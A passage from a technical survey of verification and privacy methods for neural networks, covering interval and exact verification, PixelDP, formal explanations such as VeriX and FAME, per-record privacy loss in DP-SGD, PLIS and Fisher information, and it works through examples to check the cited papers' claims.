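One can also follow the range of values that each unit may take, instead of slopes. The applicant with x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) has a score of 0.25. If her income can be anything from 0 to 1, the sum 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 lies between −1.4 and 0.6, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.6. Her tenure adds 0.25, which puts the score between 0.25 and 0.85. The largest possible change is therefore 0.6, which is exactly the local sensitivity of income. The same calculation gives exact values of 0 for savings and 0.25 for tenure.

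Intervals become loose when a feature reaches the output along paths that partly cancel. Suppose a score rises with income a up to 0.5 and then stays level. A network can compute this as max(0, a) − max(0, a − 0.5). The first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the score between −0.5 and 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently, when both depend on the same income.

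Linear bounds preserve some of this connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines that depend on the input. For incomes between 0 and 1, the second unit is never below a − 0.5 and never above 0.5a. Subtracting these lines from a shows that the score is at most 0.5 and at least 0.5a, which gives the true range of 0 to 0.5. In a large network, the lines fit less well and the error builds up from layer to layer.

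### Exact verification

An exact method splits the problem into cases according to which units are on. In each case, the network is a linear function, so its largest value is easy to find.

The global sensitivity of income in the lender's model is the largest difference in score between two applicants with the same savings and tenure but different incomes. If the unit is off for both applicants, their scores are equal. If it is on for only one, the scores differ by the unit's output, which is at most 1. If it is on for both, both incomes are at least 0.5, so the incomes differ by at most 0.5 and the scores by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. The global sensitivity is therefore 1.

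A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 units. Verification programs use bounds to rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases would probably still take too long to solve.

A verifier is sound if it certifies only true statements and complete if it can certify every true statement. Exact methods are both. Methods that use intervals or linear bounds are sound but incomplete, so a feature may be harmless even if they fail to prove it.

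### PixelDP: an image as a database

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced PixelDP, which adds noise to a network so that a limit is easy to prove. It is the most literal transfer of differential privacy to a model's features, treating the image as the database and each pixel as a row. It is meant to defend against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong prediction. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign.

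The designer chooses ε and the size L of the change that the network should withstand. The network then adds Laplace noise of scale ΔL/ε to the output of an early layer, where Δ is the largest ratio of change in that output to change in the image. Adding the noise early means only the first layer needs a limit on its slope. The later layers use only the noisy values, and no computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee.

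Let A(x) be the noisy score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to one class for the image x. For any image x′ within L of x, and any threshold t, the privacy inequality says that

Pr[A(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t].

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral of Pr[A(x) > t] over t from 0 to 1. Integrating both sides therefore gives the same limit for the average scores:

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)].

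PixelDP predicts the class with the highest average score. Suppose this average is p for the winning class and q for the runner-up. After any change of size up to L, the winner still has at least p/e^ε, and every other class has at most e^ε·q. The prediction therefore cannot change if

p > e^(2ε) · q.

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee with a δ, which adds (1 + e^ε)δ to the right-hand side.

For example, let p = 0.8, q = 0.15 and ε = 0.5. After a change of size L, the winner has at least 0.48 and the runner-up at most 0.25, so the prediction is safe. The same noise also gives a weaker guarantee against larger changes, because ε grows in proportion to the size of the change. The condition holds until e^(2ε) reaches 0.8/0.15, which happens at ε ≈ 0.84, so this prediction is safe against changes of up to about 1.67L.

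PixelDP has to estimate the average scores by running the network many times with fresh noise. With 300 runs and ten classes, Hoeffding's inequality puts all the estimates within 0.1 of the true averages with 95% probability. In the example, p could then be as low as 0.7 and q as high as 0.25. The condition requires p to exceed 2.72 × 0.25 = 0.68, so the certificate still holds narrowly. More runs would reduce both the margin of error and the 5% chance that the certificate is wrong.

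Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. On both, about 60% of the test predictions were correct and certified against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. PixelDP was the first certified defence for a network of ImageNet scale, but a length of 0.1 is so small that a visible sticker would exceed it. It allows one colour value to change by 0.1, or all 268,203 values in an ImageNet picture by about 0.0002 each.

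PixelDP's certificate sets the same limit for all changes of a given size, so it does not rank pixels. If the noise is added directly to the image, a corner pixel that doesn't affect the prediction has the same guaranteed limit as a pixel in the middle of the stop sign. Adding the noise after the first layer still doesn't distinguish between pixels, because the noise is scaled to the largest effect that any pixel has on that layer. The certificate also applies only to the noisy network's average output, and the original network's output may change more in response to the same input change.

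PixelDP's guarantee applies to the image at prediction time. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) points out that PixelDP does not protect the training data.

### Formal explanations

Verification can also show which features are enough to determine a prediction. A formal explanation is a set of features such that no permitted change to the other features can alter the prediction while those in the set keep their values. For example, the lender approves scores of 0.6 or more. While the applicant's income stays at 0.4, her savings have no effect and her tenure contributes at most 0.5. The lender will therefore reject her whatever her savings and tenure are, so her income alone is a formal explanation of the rejection.

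VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues, finds such a set by going through the features one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can change when the current feature varies together with all those already freed. If the verifier proves that it cannot, VeriX frees the current feature too. Otherwise the feature stays in the explanation, and a complete verifier supplies an altered input that changes the prediction. For a model that outputs a number, the verifier checks whether the output can change by more than a chosen tolerance. That tolerance then limits the joint local sensitivity of all the freed features.

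The order in which VeriX tries to free features can change the explanation. The earlier classifier returns 1 only for people who are old and have a high income, so for a young person with a low income, VeriX can free either feature but not both. If it starts with income, the explanation is "young", and if it starts with age, the explanation is "low income". Both explanations are minimal, meaning that removing a feature from either would break the guarantee. A feature left out of a formal explanation can therefore still be important.

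VeriX uses a sensitivity score to choose the order in which it checks pixels. It blacks out or inverts each pixel in turn, records the change in the network's confidence, and starts with the pixels that have the least effect. The score has no guarantee, but a poor score can only make the explanation larger, not wrong. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Each explanation took about three minutes to compute for a small, fully connected network. In these tests, each pixel outside the explanation could change by up to 5% of its range. A larger limit leaves more pixels in the explanation, and a smaller one can leave none, as a limit of 1% did for one picture of a zero.

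Exact checks soon become slow. With a limit of 3%, they took between 1.4 and 3.6 hours per explanation on convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. A sound but incomplete verifier handled much larger networks, taking 31 minutes with about 51,000 units and 2.4 hours with about 106,000. Its explanations are still valid but may be larger than necessary. On the small digit network, they averaged 331 pixels, compared with 181 for the exact checks.

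### Faster formal explanations

Testing many features together can save time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests whether a whole block of features can be freed and divides the block only if the test fails.

Another way is to verify a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave similarly and widens the output into intervals that contain everything the original network could produce. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If a test fails only because the intervals are too wide, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

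Bassan and colleagues also checked how often faster methods that rely on sampling find a truly sufficient set. Anchors succeeded for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. Another such method, SIS, did worse on all three.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to free many pixels at once. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper bound on the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit. The bound holds for all permitted images, so there is a fixed maximum that changing each pixel can add to it. FAME can free any set of pixels if, for every rival, these maximums add up to less than the predicted class's lead.

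Suppose the winner leads one rival by 10 and another by 20, and three pixels have these costs:

| Pixel | Cost against first rival | Cost against second rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| Winner's lead | 10 | 20 |

FAME can free A and B, whose contributions add up to 5 against the first rival and 11 against the second. It cannot also free C, because the total against the first rival would then be 12. Unlike local feature sensitivities, these contributions add up to a valid limit, because the linear bound holds when all the features change together.

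After freeing a batch, FAME computes tighter bounds and looks for more pixels to free. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+ on four small networks, the simplest with two hidden layers of ten units each. The table shows the average number of features per explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s |
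| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ every time and gave smaller explanations for three of the four networks. Its explanations can be smaller even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimal ones, because an input can have several minimal explanations of different sizes.

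Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network for CIFAR-10, with five convolutional layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while a single round of batch freeing freed only about 5. The paper also reports an average of 241 for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the additional step should only free more pixels. Even the higher figure leaves more than half of the image in the explanation, although the permitted change was less than 1% of each pixel's range. A guarantee of this kind is reliable, but a person may learn little from it about which parts of the image the network used.

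### The effect of one training record

Researchers have also used verification to study how a prediction depends on the training data. In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) ask whether removing any one record from the training set would change the label that a classifier gives to an input. If no such removal would change the label, its local sensitivity for that input is zero. This is local sensitivity in the original sense used in differential privacy, because the neighbours are datasets and the computation includes training.

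The direct way to check whether any one training record affects a prediction is to train one network on all the records and another without each record in turn, then run the input through all of them. For a dataset of 36,000 Twitter accounts, this means training 36,001 networks. In tests on four datasets, this check took an average of 25 seconds per input, which is too slow for an online service.

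Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, LUCID, does most of its computation in advance by finding a confidence threshold for each label. Confidence is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The threshold is an upper limit on the confidence that the full network can have in a label when at least one of the other networks disagrees. Any prediction with a confidence above the threshold therefore has a local sensitivity of zero. A prediction below the threshold may also have a local sensitivity of zero, because all the networks may still agree.

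The threshold has to hold for every possible input, not only for those in a test set. LUCID expresses the search for this threshold as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for the state of each unit. Solving this problem separately for each omitted record was impractical, as the solver finished fewer than 5% of the networks in a test with an eight-hour limit.

LUCID instead combines many networks into a "hyper-network", in which each weight is an interval containing that weight's value in every network. One calculation then covers the whole group. If the result is too loose, LUCID splits the group into clusters of similar networks and repeats the calculation. It also limits how far each unit in the hyper-network can differ from its counterpart in the full network. In tests on two networks, these limits made the search about 100 times faster.

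The datasets had 2,800 to about 36,000 training records and 7 to 23 features. The networks were small, typically with two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units, and the analysis took 4.8 hours on average. For the smaller Twitter network, the thresholds were 0.51 and 0.54, and most test inputs had a higher confidence.

LUCID uses the thresholds to protect privacy. It returns the label unchanged if the confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise chooses a label at random, with extra weight on the predicted label that depends on ε. At ε = 0 there is no extra weight, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The direct check with all the networks would have reduced accuracy by only 0.12 points, so LUCID added most of its noise to inputs that did not need it. At ε = 1, LUCID lost 1.1 points of accuracy, while two methods of differentially private training lost 14.3 and 2.7.

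This comparison favours LUCID, because the two training methods give a stronger guarantee that holds for every possible dataset. LUCID provides individual differential privacy, which protects only the records in the given dataset. Its thresholds also depend on those records, so an observer who works out where the random labels begin might learn something about the data, as with noise scaled to local sensitivity.

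A confidence above the threshold proves that removing any single record would not change the label. It does not show whether removing two records would change it, or how much each record affected the underlying scores. When a prediction does depend on one record, LUCID does not identify that record, but the direct check would, by showing which of the networks predict a different label.

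## Finding which attributes expose a training record

LUCID can show that no single training record decides a label. A record can still leave traces in a network's weights, and some of its features may leave more than others. Researchers have tried to locate these traces by differentiating the record's privacy loss with respect to its features, much as one differentiates a prediction to explain it. Privacy loss measures how much the training process reveals about the record. Privacy researchers usually call the features attributes.

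### Individual privacy loss

At each training step, DP-SGD takes a batch of records and computes each record's gradient, here the derivatives of the network's error on that record with respect to the weights. It scales any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component of the total. An attacker may see the noisy total.

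Suppose the gradients of the other records add up to v, and one more record has the gradient g. With that record in the batch, the noisy total follows a normal distribution centred on v + g. Without it, the centre is v. If the attacker observes the total o, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

(2g·(o − v) − ‖g‖²) / (2σ²),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the record was in the batch, o − v is g plus noise, so this logarithm averages ‖g‖²/(2σ²). A record with a long gradient is therefore easier to detect, and more noise makes it harder.

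Rényi differential privacy, a version of differential privacy that suits long sequences of steps, gives extra weight to outputs where the ratio is large. A number α above 1 sets the amount of extra weight, and the loss becomes

α‖g‖² / (2σ²).

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, derive this as a record's individual privacy loss. Standard accounting uses C in place of ‖g‖ for every record. Summing the losses over successive steps and adding log(1/δ)/(α − 1) gives an ordinary ε for a chosen δ.

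For example, suppose training takes 100 steps on the whole dataset, with C = 1, σ = 20 and δ = 0.00001. With the best choice of α for each record, ε is 2.52 for a record whose gradient has length 1 at every step and 0.48 for one whose gradient always has length 0.2.

Differences of this kind are common in practice. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) computed ε for individual records in several datasets and found that most had a lower value than the worst case. Records that the network fitted badly tended to have a higher ε, so the groups with the lowest accuracy also had the least privacy. On CIFAR-10, the average ε of the class with the lowest test accuracy was 44.2% higher than that of the class with the highest. In a test on photographs of faces, the corresponding gap between racial groups was 35.1%.

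A publisher cannot simply announce a record's individual ε as a guarantee, because the value depends on the record, and a low one reveals that the record is typical. Feldman and Zrnic instead use the individual losses inside a filter, which drops each record from training once its total privacy loss reaches a budget fixed in advance. The formal guarantee is that budget, which is the same for everyone.

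Other systems let people choose their own privacy budgets, then use each person's record more or less often depending on the budget. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) shows that how often such a system uses one person's record depends on everyone's choices. Participants who coordinate their budgets can therefore raise another person's risk without breaking the formal guarantee. The paper's attacks succeeded against 62% of the people they targeted.

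### A formula for the gradient length

The gradient length is a single number for the whole record. Differentiating it again, with respect to the features, shows which features raise it. Ziller and colleagues built a tool that can do this without any data. It keeps the inputs as named variables, works out a formula for the derivative, and compiles it into fast code, whereas ordinary training software computes the derivative's value at one input.

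For their example of a person's age a times weight w divided by the square of height h, the length of the gradient with respect to the three features is

√(w² + a² + 4a²w²/h²) / h².

An analyst can study this expression before opening the database.

Because the ranking of the features is based on derivatives, it depends on their units. For a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg and is 1.70 m tall, height accounts for almost the whole gradient if it is in metres, but age ranks first if height is in centimetres.

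Ziller and colleagues also proposed using such formulas in DP-SGD. If the inputs and weights stay within fixed ranges, the formula gives a maximum gradient length, so the program no longer needs to shorten long gradients. They warn that restricting the weights may hinder training.

The main obstacle is compilation time, which grows with the square of the number of weights. Ziller and colleagues estimate that compiling a network with 2.5 million weights takes about 60 hours on one processor core. A network ten times larger would therefore take about 250 days. Each network design needs compiling only once, but this still takes too long to use the tool on most modern networks.

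### Partial sensitivity

Müller and colleagues used this tool to introduce partial sensitivity, which is meant to show how much each feature contributes to a person's privacy loss. They define it as the gradient of the gradient length,

∇‖∇f(x)‖,

where f is a function of one person's features x. A few lines later, they derive a simpler expression for it, in which each derivative is divided by the gradient length:

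∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

These two expressions are not equal. The derivation differentiates the gradient length with respect to the components of the gradient, when it should differentiate with respect to each feature. It therefore omits the second derivatives of f.

The definition and the derived formula give different results for the paper's own example, f(a, b) = a² + e^(2b − a). At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gradient is (1, 2), with a length of √5 ≈ 2.236. The definition gives a partial sensitivity of (−0.447, 2.683), while the derived formula gives (0.447, 0.894), so even the sign for a differs. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 shortens the gradient to 2.232, which confirms the negative sign given by the definition.

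The gradient of a linear function such as 3a + 4b is (3, 4) everywhere, so its length is always 5. The definition therefore gives (0, 0), while the formula gives (0.6, 0.8). Müller and colleagues describe partial sensitivity as each feature's "fractional contribution" to the gradient length. Only the formula comes close to this, since the squares of its components, 0.36 and 0.64, sum to 1. But the formula is then an ordinary gradient score on a different scale. The definition instead measures how the gradient length would change if the feature changed.

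The example has another problem. Suppose an analyst publishes the sum of f(a, b) over everyone in a database, with Gaussian noise added. Removing one person changes the sum by that person's value of f, so the formula of Feldman and Zrnic should use that value. Müller and colleagues use the length of f's gradient instead. The two happen to be close at (1, 0.5), where they are 2 and 2.24. But for the linear function, the gradient length is 5 for everyone, even though a person with larger a and b changes the sum more and loses more privacy.

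Müller and colleagues let a range from 1 to 2 and b from 0.5 to 3, and report a global sensitivity of 66.19. This figure is too low however sensitivity is defined. At a = 1 and b = 3, the gradient length is about 331. The function ranges from 2 to about 149, so replacing one person could change the sum by 147 and removing one could change it by 149. Because privacy loss grows with the square of the sensitivity, an analyst who set the noise using 66.19 would underestimate the worst-case Rényi loss by a factor of about five.

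In the second experiment, Müller and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy images of a vertical bar and 1,000 of a horizontal bar, each 5 by 5 pixels, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. They trained it once normally and once with DP-SGD, using a clipping limit of 0.1 and noise five times that limit.

After ordinary training, partial sensitivity in the vertical-bar images was highest for pixels along the horizontal line where the other class has its bar, and vice versa. Müller and colleagues explain that a dark pixel in the wrong place would make an image an outlier and so increase its privacy loss. With DP-SGD, partial sensitivity fell for the pixels where the other class has its bar and rose for unrelated pixels. Across the images, the values also spread out around zero, whereas after ordinary training they had clustered around a few points.

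Müller and colleagues conjecture that DP-SGD evens out the influence of the pixels and may thereby keep a network from memorising identifying details. The experiment did not test memorisation, and a simpler explanation is that heavy noise during training makes the weights partly random, which would scatter the scores of all pixels even if the network had never memorised anything. It is also unclear how the scores relate to privacy loss, because their definition, as written, uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, while privacy loss in DP-SGD depends on the gradient with respect to the weights.

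### Privacy Loss-Input Susceptibility

The successor to partial sensitivity uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Mueller, Kolek and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Input Attributes Impact the Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy?*, introduced Privacy Loss-Input Susceptibility, or PLIS. (The first author is the same Tamara Müller, under a different spelling.) For a record with features x, PLIS is the gradient, with respect to x, of

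‖g‖² / σ²,

where g is again the record's gradient with respect to the weights. This quantity is proportional to the individual privacy loss. Standard training software can compute PLIS with one additional backward pass, so it needs no symbolic formula and works on much larger networks.

For example, a linear model predicts w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. If the error is ½(w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer, the gradient with respect to the weights is (w·x − y)x. With w = (1, 0), x = (1, 2), y = 0 and σ = 1, the prediction is 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and its squared length is 5. Differentiating the squared length, (w·x − y)²‖x‖², with respect to the features gives a PLIS of (12, 4).

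The second feature has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the prediction. But its PLIS is 4, because the gradient component for its weight depends on the feature's value. Without noise, anyone who saw this gradient could tell that the second feature is twice as large as the first. So a feature can expose a training record even if an explanation of the prediction would omit it.

PLIS scores are rates of change. In the example, the second feature's score of 4 means that raising that feature by 0.1 would raise the squared gradient length by about 0.4. The scores do not divide up the privacy loss, although Mueller and colleagues say that they do. In the example, they are 12 and 4, which add up to 16, while the loss is 5. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that PLIS relies on a local linear approximation and lacks the properties of Shapley values, and say that a version with those properties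 would take a great deal of computation.

#### Digits, x-rays and two reconstructed images

Mueller and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and another on chest x-rays, using DP-SGD with ε = 1. Records with a high overall PLIS were often unusual ones, such as oddly written digits and a medical image given to the digit network. A high privacy loss can therefore mean either that a record is informative or that it is an outlier from which the network learns little.

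In the maps of individual pixels, high values clustered in the meaningful parts of the image for networks trained without differential privacy, but their placement looked almost random for networks trained with DP-SGD.

To test whether PLIS can identify vulnerable records, Mueller and colleagues attacked an unprotected network. The attack tries to reconstruct an image from its gradient by searching for an input that would produce a similar gradient. They compared one image with a low overall PLIS and one with a high PLIS. The low-PLIS reconstruction scored 0.8536 for structural similarity to the original, and the high-PLIS reconstruction scored 0.9912, where 1 means identical. The gap was smaller on a second similarity measure, at 0.7323 against 0.7779. The low-PLIS reconstruction was worst in the upper right corner, where the pixels also had the lowest PLIS.

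Two images are very little evidence, and even the low-PLIS image was largely recoverable. Comparing the two records also doesn't show whether PLIS identifies the exposed features, because a larger gradient norm could explain both the higher PLIS and the better reconstruction. The only evidence that PLIS identifies those features is the match in one corner of one image.

No reconstruction succeeded with DP-SGD. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the random-looking PLIS maps may explain this, since the gradients no longer concentrate on informative pixels. But DP-SGD also adds noise to the gradients that the attacker sees, which could by itself prevent reconstruction.

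PLIS has several other limits. No theorem yet shows that a low PLIS implies differential privacy or protects against reconstruction. Clipping does not cap PLIS, because it limits a gradient's length, not how fast the gradient changes with the input. PLIS also depends on private data, so it is unsafe to publish. Finally, it requires every record's gradient at every step, so it cannot use the extra privacy from training on secret random batches.

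If a record's gradient is longer than C, exact clipping reduces it to length C, so small changes in the features don't change its clipped length. The PLIS of the clipped gradient is then zero for every feature, even though the record has the largest possible privacy loss and the direction of its gradient may still reveal a lot.

#### Later tests of PLIS

*Incentivising the federation* (Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2023) tested PLIS as a way for hospitals and other data owners to find valuable records when they train a network together. It gave each image a single score, the overall size of its PLIS. The set of highest-scoring images was fairly similar at ε = 4 and ε = 8 but very different at ε = 1. Computing the gradient-based scores almost doubled training time in some cases.

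Partway through training, they also removed the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores. At ε = 4, the network's final accuracy was 55.6% when they chose the images by PLIS, 61.8% by gradient length, and 63.6% by the size of the error. The order was the same at ε = 1 and ε = 8. Usynin and colleagues conclude that images with a high PLIS tend to be useful for training. They did not compare these results with removing images at random, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

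The result shows that PLIS differs from gradient length in practice, although Mueller and colleagues had described the overall size of PLIS as a stand-in for gradient length. Removing images by the two scores led to accuracies about six points apart. The experiments removed whole images and did not test the scores of individual pixels.

For language models, the corresponding features are the tokens of a training text. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) breaks down by token the signal an attacker uses to guess whether a text was in the training data. Some tokens contribute much more than others, and their ranking shifts during training before it settles. A text's signal is an average over its tokens, so these contributions add up, unlike PLIS scores. The risk comes from the combined effect of many tokens, so deleting a few conspicuous words may not remove it.

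### Fisher information loss

An older measure is based on how accurately an attacker could estimate a feature. Fisher information measures how much a random output reveals about an unknown quantity. If the output has Gaussian noise with variance σ², the Fisher information is the squared length of the derivative of the noiseless output with respect to that quantity, divided by σ². If this value is η², the Cramér–Rao inequality says that any unbiased estimate of the quantity (one that is right on average, whatever the true value) has a standard deviation of at least 1/η.

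Suppose a publisher releases the mean age of 1,000 people with noise of standard deviation 0.01 years. The derivative of the mean with respect to each age is 0.001, so η = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. No unbiased estimate of one person's age can therefore have a standard deviation below 1/η = 10 years. An attacker who knows the other 999 ages can reach this limit by multiplying the published mean by 1,000 and subtracting the sum of those ages.

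Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021) applied this to trained models in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* and called η the Fisher information loss. For a whole record, they took the largest value over all directions in which its features could change. For a single feature, they used only that feature's entry, which assumes the attacker knows everything else.

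Fisher information uses the whole change in the gradient as a feature varies, while PLIS uses only the part that changes the gradient's length. The table compares them in the linear model with w = (1, 0), x = (1, 2), σ = 1 and three possible correct answers y. Each pair in the table gives the values for the first and second features.

| y | Gradient | Squared length | PLIS | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
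| 0 | (1, 2) | 5 | (12, 4) | (8, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 6 | (−5, −10) | 125 | (0, 100) | (20, 25) |

A PLIS of 0 does not show that a feature is safe. At y = 6, the first feature has a PLIS of 0 because a small change in it changes the gradient's direction but not its length. But the feature's Fisher information is 20, so the Cramér–Rao inequality would allow an attacker to estimate it with a standard deviation as low as 1/√20 ≈ 0.22.

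At y = 1, the model predicts the correct answer exactly, so the gradient is zero. The noisy total then has the same distribution as it would without the record, and both the individual privacy loss and PLIS are zero. But an attacker who knows the record is present can still learn about its first feature, because other values of that feature would have produced a different gradient. Fisher information measures this because it compares the record with slightly different versions of itself, whereas individual privacy loss only compares the record's presence with its absence.

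Hannun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear model trained to recognise the digits 0 and 1. Fisher information loss generally rose with gradient length, but images with a high loss occurred at all gradient lengths. The two approaches can also give similar results. In a linear regression on artificial data, Mueller and colleagues found that PLIS and Fisher information were both high on average for an informative feature and near zero for two uninformative ones.

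#### Tests with real attributes

Hannun and colleagues then tested whether their measure predicts how well attacks on a specific attribute succeed. One dataset held the medical details of 4,819 patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attacker knew everything except one patient's variant of a gene that affects the dose, and tried each of the three variants to see which would best reproduce the published model. In a second test, which used the census data on incomes, the attacker tried to infer marital status.

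In both tests, the attack worked much better on the tenth of people with the highest Fisher information loss than on the tenth with the lowest. Hannun and colleagues then retrained the models repeatedly, each time giving less weight to the most exposed records. After ten rounds, the attack worked about equally well on everyone.

This is much better evidence than the two reconstructed x-rays, because it covers many people and a definite secret. However, the models were linear, and the test compared the same attribute across different people, which does not show that the measure correctly ranks different attributes of one person. Guo, Karrer and colleagues partly addressed the limitation to linear models by extending the measure to DP-SGD in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022). They found that a record's score on the measure closely matched how vulnerable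 the record was to reconstruction, and noted that the score has to stay secret.

The full table of derivatives has one entry for every pair of an input feature and a weight. For large networks it is usually too big to store, so some researchers summarise it. In *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020) used the network's output as a stand-in for private properties such as gender, and measured how strongly each layer's gradients reacted to changes in it. In three networks trained on photographs of faces, the gradients of the most sensitive layer also best revealed such properties to an attacker. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021) applies the same idea to the private input itself. These summaries show which layer leaks information, but not which features of the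 record it exposes.

### Detecting a record and reconstructing it

A privacy guarantee that does little to hide whether a record was in the data can still make the record's contents hard to recover. At ε = 2, an attacker may be able to guess correctly up to 88% of the time whether a record was included. Guo and colleagues show that, under the same guarantee, an unbiased estimate of an unknown value between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at least about 20.

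Equal privacy parameters do not ensure equal protection against reconstruction either. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that changes only the direction of a gradient. At the same level of Rényi differential privacy, Gaussian noise gave more accurate networks, but directional noise protected better against reconstruction. This fits the linear example, where a change in the gradient's direction revealed a feature that its length did not.

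The bounds for unbiased estimates have a serious weakness, because real attackers can use what they know about the population. In the example of the published mean age, the unbiased estimate has a typical error of 10 years. If ages in the population have a standard deviation of 20 years, an attacker can reduce the error to 8.9 years by moving this estimate partway towards the population average.

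Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derived a bound for DP-SGD that holds for every attacker, including one who knows the population's distribution and all the other records. It combines two quantities. One is an upper limit γ on the number of bits that training reveals about a record, which depends only on the noise and on how often training uses each record. The other is how unpredictable the chosen part of the record is to begin with. For a single feature that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the attacker's typical error is at least about

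s · 2^(−γ).

If training reveals at most one bit and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the typical error is at least 10 years.

The analyst can apply the bound to one attribute, to a region of an image, or to a measure of how similar two images look to people. On four image datasets, it guaranteed some error even at values of ε above 10. But γ covers the whole record and is the same for every feature, so the bounds for two features differ only because one is harder to guess in advance. They therefore cannot show which feature the training exposed more.

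### Guarantees for chosen features

A publisher who wants to protect particular features can also build that protection into the definition of neighbours. Ghazi and colleagues do this for single attributes, each with a limit of ε₀. They point out that at ε = 10, an attacker could in the worst case learn a secret yes-or-no fact with 99.995% accuracy. If the release also satisfies ε₀ = 1, an attacker who knows everything else about the person and initially considers both answers equally likely can guess one such attribute with at most 73% accuracy. The ε₀ limits add up when the attacker targets several attributes.

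*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and protects only the features that the publisher declares private. In one example, a model generates pictures of cars but must not reproduce real licence plates. Neighbouring datasets then differ only in a plate, and the model may learn freely from the rest of each photograph.

This can improve the results considerably. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image generator on animal faces at ε = 8 and treated a blurred version of each picture as public. A standard image-quality score, on which lower is better, improved from 286.7 to 101.9. However, the public features have no protection. Someone might recognise an unusual car without seeing its plate, so the method does not necessarily hide whether a photograph was in the training data.

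Müller and colleagues had hoped to use partial sensitivity to direct noise at the features that contribute most to privacy loss. If the partial sensitivity scores are computed from the private records, the amount of noise would reveal something about those records, just as it does when noise is scaled to local sensitivity. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the protected features beforehand, or by setting the noise from a formula and a permitted range without looking at the data.

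## Crediting the sources a language model drew on

Many systems built on language models search a database for documents relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A reader may then want to know which documents the answer depends on. Finding out requires comparing the probabilities of the possible answers with and without a document, much as differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs with and without a record. Comparing one answer from each case is not enough, because language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so two answers can differ by chance even if the document had no effect.

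### Counterfactual credit attribution

In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a rule that anyone who does not credit a work should be able to produce the same result without knowing that work. They cite a US Supreme Court opinion that if two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other, both poems are original.

A crediting algorithm M takes a set of documents S and returns an output together with a list of the documents it credits. It satisfies counterfactual credit attribution if, for every document i, either M always credits i, or

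Pr[M(S) ∈ E | M does not credit i] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S without i) ∈ E] + δ

for every set E of possible results, and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. A result here means the output and the credit list together.

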